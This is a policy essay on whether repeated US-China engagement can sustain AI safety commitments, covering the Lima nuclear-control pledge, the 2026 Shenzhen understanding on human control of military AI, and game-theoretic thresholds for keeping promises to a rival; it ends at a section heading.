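# Whether repeated engagement can sustain joint AI safety commitments between ideologically opposed states

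## What would it mean for repeated talks to sustain a promise between rivals?

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with artificial intelligence. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

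Governments that distrust each other have made promises about shared dangers before, above all about nuclear weapons, and have often kept meeting in the hope that regular contact would sustain those promises. Sceptics answer that rivals keep only the promises that suit them, and that the meetings achieve nothing or, worse, benefit the other side. Supporters and sceptics often misunderstand each other because "talks", "commitment" and "sustain" can each mean very different things.

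### Talks and promises

Engagement means regular contact with a rival, official or unofficial, to influence its conduct or manage a risk that both face. Diplomats classify it by who takes part. Track 1 is for officials. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Track 2 is for private experts, many of them former officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a participant, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that much of its value comes from deniability, because participants can try out ideas that both governments remain free to disown. Track 1.5 brings officials and private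 experts together, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity.

A joint commitment is a promise that two governments make to each other or in parallel, and it can be very loose. The Shenzhen understanding is among the loosest, and even its scope is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent speaking first of "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation", a much narrower category. Without a text, nobody outside the room can tell which one the presidents meant. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

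Parallel declarations are a little firmer. The United States committed in 2022 to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to make the same commitment, as Manoj Harjani recounted in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). Joint statements with agreed wording are firmer still. Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued one in Shenzhen on the same day as the unwritten AI understanding, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

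Some commitments are confidence-building measures, steps such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon or technology. One example is the direct line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House announced it together with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls the same talks an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. When Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue on 10 November, he left open whether the line was working yet, according to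 VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Treaties, at the far end of the range, are legally binding, but legal force is separate from verification, the means by which one party finds out whether the other is keeping its word. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its members in law but has no inspectors. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in 1985, no treaty obliged him to, but foreign seismographs would have registered a large explosion. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was both legally binding and verified, with American and Soviet inspectors visiting each other's missile sites.

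### The dangers both governments name

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In the Chinese government's published summary of the Shenzhen meeting, as carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he wants the two sides to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

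The fear about misuse by non-state groups is that terrorists or criminals will get hold of a frontier model, one of the most capable general systems of its time, and use it to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent promised a protocol in May 2026 to keep such groups away from the most powerful models.

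An AI error, or a misreading of what the other side's machines were doing, could push a crisis towards a war that neither government wanted. Edelman thinks anxiety about such unintended military escalation unites the two countries more than anything else.

The overlap is real but partial, because each government counts the other, or the other's products, among the risks of AI. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks.

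### Four ways that talks might work on conduct

Suppose the promise on military AI holds for twenty years, and officials meet twice a year throughout. The meetings might have helped by giving each government more to lose from cheating. A government that defects, meaning it breaks a commitment openly or in secret for advantage, risks losing whatever it hoped to gain from later rounds. (The theory of repeated games gives a mathematical answer to how large that loss must be.) Having many meetings scheduled helps. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Ryan Hass, a former US official who works with Edelman on the Brookings dialogue, said of the May summit that two leaders who announce AI talks, knowing they will meet again in September,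 have set themselves a deadline for some progress.

Linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on concessions on another, can raise the stakes further, because a government caught cheating on AI might lose a tariff cut as well. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over other issues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, but the presidents still met. Harjani warned in 2024 that nobody can fully seal off talks on AI from the wider relationship. That still looks right, and a worse dispute could end the talks for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The victim also has to notice the cheating, and both sides have to expect the relationship to continue. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but their time in office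 is a short horizon for a promise about AI.

Talks can also supply information, which helps each side make fewer mistakes about the other even if neither changes its aims. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials defended the AI dialogue on the grounds that it gives Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Most of what Bessent has planned also involves sharing information, from comparing how each country tests models before release to sending alerts after an accident. But Beijing has good reason to hide the vulnerabilities Washington wants to learn about, and either government can use a meeting to mislead the other.

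Persuasion requires more, since it must change what the rival believes or wants. A Chinese official who leaves the talks convinced that a certain kind of system could escape its operators' control will argue for restraint at home even if no American is watching. Scholars call such a change socialisation when it results from contact with others and their norms, lasts, and affects a state's conduct or aims. Edelman thinks it significant that people in Beijing now admit that the technology is advancing faster than their own government can keep up, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes AI risk as a shared issue that may transcend the two countries' geopolitical interests. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because Chinese experts can watch the same models and read the same papers as American ones, and may well have reached these views on their own.

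The remaining possibility is that talks legitimise a rival government by making its objectionable conduct seem acceptable. This mainly affects onlookers: allies, voters and other states. It may also give the rival a reason to keep its word, because a government treated as an equal could lose that standing by breaking it. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The White House had used nearly the same wording in its September fact sheet. Supporters of engagement would see this as an easy way to give Beijing a stake in good behaviour, while critics would say that Washington gave Beijing status and got only a phrase in return.

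This disagreement stems from an ambiguity in the word "normalise". To normalise a rival's conduct can mean bringing it closer to accepted norms, or it can mean that everyone else gets used to the conduct and stops objecting. Protests decline in both cases. If American officials complain about Chinese cyberattacks in the first round of talks and no longer mention them in the tenth, either the attacks have stopped or the officials have given up raising them. Judging whether engagement has worked therefore requires a record of the attacks themselves.

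### What ideological opposition adds

Norway and Iceland can quarrel over mackerel quotas without either fearing the other's system of government. They disagree about an amount, which they can split. Ideological opponents also quarrel over what kind of government the other side has.

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argued that the more two leaderships differ in their beliefs about how to order domestic politics, the greater the threat each will see in the other, even if the balance of power stays the same. He argued that this happens because leaders worry that the rival's example will encourage their own domestic opponents, expect a government with opposite principles to turn hostile eventually, and misread each other's signals because they start from different assumptions.

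The expectation of eventual hostility does the most damage to a promise on AI. A government that believes conflict is coming anyway will take little comfort from five years of good conduct, and it will care little about losing future talks if it cheats. There is more hope for reducing misread signals, since regular meetings might help.

Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 is evidence against the argument. The two governments were deeply opposed. Mao Zedong's China was still in the Cultural Revolution and was arming North Vietnam, which American forces were fighting. They still reached some agreement, largely because both feared the Soviet Union, whose troops had clashed with China's along their border in 1969. Their joint communiqué set out the two sides' differing views in separate passages and then listed the points on which they agreed.

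Haas's defenders can reply that the Chinese-Soviet quarrel was partly ideological, and that a greater sense of threat makes cooperation harder without ruling it out. Both replies are fair, and they are consistent with Edelman's claim that the AI dialogue rests on mutual interest and never on mutual trust. The comparison with 1972 is awkward, though, because Nixon and Mao were worried about a third country, while today each government is helping to build the technology it says it fears and wants to be ahead in building it.

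### Three tests, and a pledge that passes one of them

The least demanding test of whether a commitment has been sustained is whether both governments still affirm it, preferably after a change of leader. A stricter test is whether they keep it, which outsiders can judge only with some form of verification. The strictest is whether it makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. The size of that difference is usually called depth, and it is hard to measure because it requires guessing what the states would otherwise have done.

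A commitment can pass one of these tests and fail another. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 missile treaty, so it had plenty of depth, but it did not survive. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden missile.

The reverse case is the pledge that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Xi agreed to it in 2024 with Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The pledge could easily survive for decades because it has no expiry date and needs no budget, and because a leader who renounced it would alarm the world for no gain.

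It is hard to tell whether the two governments are keeping the nuclear pledge, because foreigners cannot look inside a nuclear command post. Even inspecting the equipment would not settle the question. A president with only a few minutes to act might approve whatever the screen recommends, and a human would still, in a sense, have made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised this danger for military AI in general, warning that commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on the machine's advice unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands. Both governments could keep to the words of the pledge while human approval became a formality.

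The pledge seems shallow, in that neither side had to give up anything to make it. The United States had made the same commitment alone two years earlier. China's ruling party closely guards its command of the armed forces, so it had little wish to hand the launch decision to software. The pledge's survival so far is also weak evidence that repeated talks sustain promises. The Biden administration held only one round of AI talks with China, months before the pledge, and Hass calls that round "shambolic". The next official dialogue on AI came in September 2026, after the pledge had already lasted nearly two years.

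The pledge may not stay easy to keep. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate even if a first strike had killed the leadership. The system they eventually built, Perimeter, left the final step to a few duty officers in a bunker. If faster missiles cut warning times further, some general staff may again want the automatic version. The pledge would gain depth if it helped to stop them, but the other government would probably never find out.

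## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI since 2023, and most of it consists of promises to keep talking. Only two of their understandings limit what either government may do with the technology, and both concern human control over military force.

### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China signed a declaration along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks, but they accepted no specific obligations. The next day a smaller group of governments, which included the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before release.

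Two weeks later Biden met Xi in Woodside, near San Francisco. They announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI. Press reports had predicted that they would pledge to keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Singer argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

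The chip controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 mattered more to China's AI industry than any discussion of safety, and the Chinese diplomats who manage relations with America were the obvious people to complain about them. The Americans considered the controls a national security matter and did not want to negotiate over them. The American delegation had therefore come to discuss safety and the Chinese delegation to discuss chip controls, and each had good reason to avoid the other's subject.

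The United States and China gave different public accounts of their first AI dialogue. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* quotes a National Security Council spokesperson, who called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. China said its representatives had rebuked the United States over "restrictions and pressure". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round. They had more success at the United Nations the same year, where each co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI.

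Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this statement in their published summaries of the meeting. The presidents also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a much longer text on military AI that about sixty countries, including the United States, accepted at a conference in Seoul. Xi's agreement with Biden is therefore evidence that leaders can agree in private to commitments their governments would not sign at a large conference. The evidence is modest because the agreement was one sentence about nuclear weapons, which committed Xi to much less than the Seoul text would have.

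In December 2024, soon after the Lima pledge, Congress passed a defence law making it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. If the United States keeps the pledge, that law may be as much the reason as its promise to China.

### The gap and the restart

The two governments had planned a second round of AI talks. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), it never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the dialogue stalled. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States refused.

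Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the gap. On the way home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent had been more definite in Beijing, promising a protocol on non-state groups. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. He did not mention a protocol in the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

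Publicly, the protocol was a plan in May. By late September, Bessent was describing it only as something that future discussions could address, alongside AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government included it in its published list of results from the September summit, though officials may still be working on it.

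The Geneva talks had created no momentum. To explain why talks restarted, Singer points to changes in the technology and in China. By the spring of 2026, frontier models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to match them soon. Shanghai AI Lab had also developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that its results resembled those of his firm. Before the summit, Bessent had also spoken of "a step change in the power of one large language model".

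The AI talks stopped when the American government changed and resumed when both governments had a new reason to worry. If regular contact sustained promises, we would expect the talks to have better withstood the change of government and to have had less need of a new worry to restart them. A supporter of engagement could fairly reply that one round in Geneva was never enough to test the theory.

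Once the talks had restarted, the schedule of summits did help. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. On Sunday 20 September, days before the visit, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mainly about trade and covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end.

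Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit overall, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The two governments had held two, one or no rounds of AI talks by the end of September, depending on which meetings count. Counting both Geneva and New York gives two. In CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry calls the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, which excludes Geneva. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, reported that the "inaugural" talks would come in November, which excludes New York as well.

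### AI talks led by trade negotiators

Security officials and diplomats ran the AI talks in 2024, but by 2026 the talks were led by Bessent and He, who also run the tariff negotiations. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The change came about because David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory post in March 2026, and the trade teams were by then already discussing AI with each other. Fudan University describes the trade teams' channel as relatively frequent and stable.

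Frequent meetings are an advantage. The New York meeting was the eighth round of the trade consultations, so the men discussing AI there had a working relationship that the Geneva delegations never had time to build. As a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, they are also senior enough to commit their governments to more than heads of department can, and to take a disagreement straight to their presidents.

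AI has to compete with trade issues for officials' attention. According to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the September results included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year and further work on rare earth shortages. Each of these has an industry lobbying for it, while AI safety has much less support inside a trade ministry.

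The trade dispute also puts the AI talks at risk, because the two sides extended their tariff truce in September by only two months, to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for warning each other about dangerous AI will also be the ones raising tariffs on each other. A trade war would have hurt the AI talks under the 2024 arrangement too, but different officials would have handled the tariffs.

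Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule that restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, Mint reported. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about export controls, but the American experts had little to offer. He Lifeng is now negotiating with Bessent, who helps to write those controls. Fudan University expects the talks to lean towards trade and to make progress on export controls and the governance of models together. Singer would reject any bargain that exchanged chips for safety measures, but the new format makes such a bargain harder to exclude from the talks.

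The Treasury is also an odd place to compare tests of advanced models, because the US government set up its testing centre in the Commerce Department. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have differed publicly over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down after Shenzhen. Singer also wants the government to involve frontier AI companies, since they know their own products best and can warn officials before a discussion reveals commercial or security secrets. If neither group has a say, the 2026 talks could have the reverse of the Geneva problem, with both delegations able to discuss tariffs but not test results.

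Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, separately from the AI dialogue. After the summit, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi described a division of labour in which diplomats coordinate, the militaries keep up a regular dialogue, and the trade and finance departments strengthen their own contacts. His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement from Chinese state media. Although this division is sensible in principle, it meant that the public learned of the year's most ambitious understanding, on AI in military decisions, from the US treasury secretary, whose department has no authority over weapons.

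### Two accounts of the same agreements

The United States and China each published an official list of results from the Washington summit, and the AI items are nearly identical. Both lists include a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The names differ, and each government added minor details. The two governments' accounts differed much more after Shenzhen.

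| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Wider purpose | Bessent, in May: spread American best practices and values to the world | A path to global governance, with a central role for the United Nations |
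| Human control, Shenzhen | A human in any military decision, or in any "major military operation" | AI in general to remain "under human control" |
| Source for Shenzhen | Bessent's television interview | Official readout |

The dispute over the name shows how each government handles an unconfirmed agreement. Trump wrote after the September talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The White House then listed the term among the things the two leaders had agreed on. China's list left it out, and the foreign ministry said only that it respected American usage, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American fact sheet may well have listed as an agreement what was only a polite remark by Xi.

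The wording has also moved in Beijing's direction. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit, the two countries were to build a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American version had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words as in the Chinese list. Wang explained that respect covers each side's territorial integrity, choice of social system and core interests. American officials may read less into the word than he does. Still, repeated meetings had changed an official American text within four months, and no one can show as much change in AI safety practice over the same period.

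What the two countries agreed in Shenzhen is the hardest to determine. Bessent described a rule about military decisions, but Xi's call for human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was not specific to the military. Xi had already made the same call in Washington in September, so someone who read only the Chinese accounts would conclude that he was repeating it in Shenzhen.

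It is unclear whether Xi agreed to the military rule. He may have, and Beijing may have left it unpublished out of habitual secrecy about its armed forces or to stop critics from holding it to the wording. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark and Bessent may have given it a military meaning. Lima makes the second explanation slightly more likely, because Beijing was willing to publish a sentence on nuclear weapons and another on military AI there, so it does not keep every such understanding secret. The treatment of "super intelligence" in September is another reason for caution about American summaries.

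The United States could have removed the doubt by writing the rule down, but did not. When The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China had released its readout and Washington had not yet published its own account. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but it did not specify what kind.

Trump's remarks leave the matter unsettled. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because America could lose its lead. In the same week as the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

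Even if Bessent's account is right, what the rule would forbid depends on its scope. Both navies have warships with guns that can track an incoming missile and fire at it without a person approving each shot. If humans must take part in "any military decisions", switching those guns to automatic might break the rule. If the rule covers only a "major military operation", it allows the guns and nearly everything else that either force does today, because generals and presidents still give the orders that start wars. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

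Both countries' militaries nonetheless plan to give AI a larger role. On 30 September, five days after the Washington summit, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an opponent. Neither plan necessarily breaks the Shenzhen rule. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon has built many autonomous weapons under it. The Shenzhen rule fits easily with both countries' existing plans, so it is unlikely to be changing them.

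### After Shenzhen

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in or by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had formally confirmed 27 November as the date, within the trade mechanism, and that the two teams had been settling the agenda, topics and participants in person and online. It named no official or document as its source for the date. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary published by Caixin on 24 November 2026, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A picture caption beside the commentary still gave the date of the next dialogue only as November.

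Searches of English- and Chinese-language news up to early December found no report that the round took place. The meeting may have been postponed. 27 November was an odd choice of date because it was the day after Thanksgiving, when much of Washington is on holiday. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may decide that the contacts in Shenzhen count as the promised exchange. Before the summit, Bessent had said it would advance the new dialogue.

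If the round slipped by a few weeks, the delay itself would do little harm. It would still be a poor sign, because a promise to hold a meeting is very easy to keep and is one of the few promises in this field that the public can easily check. The 2024 dialogue also began with one round and a general intention to hold another.

The next opportunity for an AI agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and meet him there, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, sources had described the summit to the South China Morning Post as a backdrop for such a meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). The summit's agenda includes new technologies, deregulation and energy security, as Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* reported on 4 December.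 Neither government had by then announced an AI agreement for the presidents to sign in Miami. Even a one-sentence written version of the Shenzhen rule, printed in both readouts, would give it the same standing as the Lima pledge.

### How the commitments score

The table below scores each commitment on survival, observable compliance and depth. The scores are judgements, and those on depth are the least certain.

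The two countries have the worst record on their promises to meet, which are the easiest to observe, while their best record is on the Lima pledge about nuclear command, which outsiders cannot check. A broken promise to hold talks makes the news within weeks, but a broken promise about nuclear command might never come to light, so a promise that appears unbroken may not have been kept.

| Commitment | Survival | Observable compliance | Depth |
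|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Neither government has withdrawn | None: it sets no specific duty | Very low |
| Government talks on AI, agreed at Woodside in November 2023 and again in Beijing in May 2026 | Lapsed in 2025, revived in 2026 | High: rounds in May 2024 and September 2026, none between | Low, though officials would probably not have met without it |
| Human control over nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Neither side has renounced it, and it has outlasted Biden's presidency | None | Low for now; higher if either military comes to want automatic launch |
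| Protocol to keep models from non-state groups, promised by Bessent in May 2026 | Doubtful: missing from both September lists | Nothing to check yet | Potentially high, if it changes who can obtain the models |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments affirm it | Partial: they can announce that it works, but outsiders may never see an alert | Unknown until a serious incident |
| Next exchange by or in November 2026 | No report of it by early December | High | Very low |
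| Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Too early to say; only American officials have described it | None | Low if it covers only "major" operations, high if it covers every military decision |

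## When is it rational to keep a promise to a rival?

Suppose Washington and Beijing each promise not to train AI systems above a certain size until they can show that such systems stay under control. Each government wants the other to keep its promise, and each could gain an advantage by secretly breaking its own. Game theorists model this kind of problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one government's payoff for each combination of choices in a single year.

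| | The rival keeps its promise | The rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The government keeps its promise | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The government breaks its promise | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Breaking the promise gives a government a higher payoff whatever its rival does, 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its promise and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. If the governments face the choice only once, both will break their promises and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 by keeping them.

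### How the future changes the choice

Cheating is less attractive if the rival can respond next year. The size of this effect depends on the discount factor, d, which measures how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A government has a low d if it is impatient or doubts the relationship will last another year.

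The argument also requires that neither side knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. A president near the end of a final term is in a similar position, unless he cares what his successor inherits.

The harshest response to cheating is never to cooperate again. Against a rival that would respond this way, an honest government gets 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − d) altogether. A government that cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty is at least as good when

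d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), where he described two computer tournaments of the repeated game. Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat in both, and it won both. Because the punishment ends as soon as the cheat behaves, a rival can try alternating, breaking its promise one year and keeping it the next, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worth 5/(1 − d²), and steady cooperation beats it when

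d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

A government that discounts the future by a tenth each year easily meets both thresholds. But meeting them only makes cooperation possible. If each government expects the other to cheat every year, each does best to cheat as well, however much it values the future. Talks might help two governments move from mutual cheating to cooperation, although the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

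Axelrod advised people who want cooperation to make their dealings longer-lasting and more frequent, so that the next round matters more. In the model, a round is the time it takes a victim to notice cheating and respond. Monthly summits between Trump and Xi would not shorten that time if nobody at the meetings learned anything about what the other side's laboratories were doing.

### Cheating in secret

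The thresholds above assume that both governments see every breach. Suppose instead that the rival catches a cheat with probability q each year, and then retaliates for good. A year of cheating gains T − R, which is 2. Being caught costs R − P, also 2, in every later year, and at d = 0.9 those losses add up to 18. Cheating does not pay if q times 18 is at least 2, so q must be at least 11%. In general,

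q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P)).

The threshold is the same whether a government plans to cheat once or to continue until its rival catches it. With an 11% chance of detection each year, a persistent cheat would escape for nine years on average and still gain nothing. Slow but certain detection could also deter cheating. With these payoffs, a government that knew it would face retaliation after six years of cheating would do worse than an honest one, but with seven years it would do better.

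A promise on AI can be worth something without near-perfect inspection, but this depends on cheating bringing only a modest gain each year and on the relationship having a long future. Many people who work on AI doubt that either condition holds.

### What if the race has a winner?

Suppose that cheating on a promise to limit AI development would give a country a decisive lead, so that T is 20 instead of 5. The gain from cheating rises from 2 to 17, and the probability of detection must rise from 11% to about 94%. (Game theorists usually require 2R to be greater than T + S, so that taking turns to exploit each other is worse than cooperating. A payoff of 20 breaks that condition, but this does not affect the comparison between honesty and cheating.)

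If T is 5 again and the race has a 40% chance of ending each year, after which nothing either side does matters, a government must multiply its ordinary discount factor of 0.9 by the 60% chance of another round. The result, 0.54, is barely above the basic threshold of one half, so keeping the promise is rational only if the rival catches cheating at least about 85% of the time.

| Situation | T | d | Yearly chance of detection needed |
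|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, long relationship | 5 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Cheating brings a decisive lead | 20 | 0.9 | 94% |
| 40% yearly chance that the race ends | 5 | 0.54 | 85% |
| Decisive lead and a 40% chance of an end | 20 | 0.54 | Impossible: even certain detection is too weak |

The 40% is an illustration, not a forecast, and whether a decisive lead in AI is possible remains in dispute. But the calculation depends on what the two governments believe, and the American president has been clear about his belief. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, that "whoever wins SI wins."

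Trump had already used almost the same words in September to reject calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a slower pace, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reported. Later that month he told a White House audience that the race would have a winner and a loser, and questioned whether anyone could come second, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

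A leader who believes this will be strongly tempted to cheat and will expect the relationship to end soon. He will also fear keeping the promise while the other side wins. Even if Xi does not share the belief but thinks Trump holds it, he has reason to expect cheating and to prepare for it by cheating first.

Still, the belief matters more for some promises than for others. Frudd reported that when CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI while trying to win the race, he called the two matters "very different" and said that keeping humans in charge of major operations had nothing to do with competition. He has a point, because a military that let software launch attacks might gain something in a war, but it would not bring its country any closer to building the most capable model. The 94% figure applies to a promise to slow down or limit frontier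 models, where a breach could itself produce the lead. A promise about who approves an attack may be closer to the first row of the table, at least in peacetime.

All these figures rest on heavy simplifications. The payoffs are invented, although the detection threshold depends only on the discount factor and on the gain from cheating relative to the yearly loss from retaliation. The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a company might break a promise that its government meant to keep. It gives both countries the same payoffs every year, although one of them is ahead and the technology keeps changing. It also assumes that retaliation will follow, but once one side catches the other cheating, both would be better off resuming cooperation than punishing each other forever, and a government that expects to be forgiven has less to fear. If retaliation lasts only three years,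 the detection threshold in the first row rises from 11% to 41%.

### Formal models of an AI race

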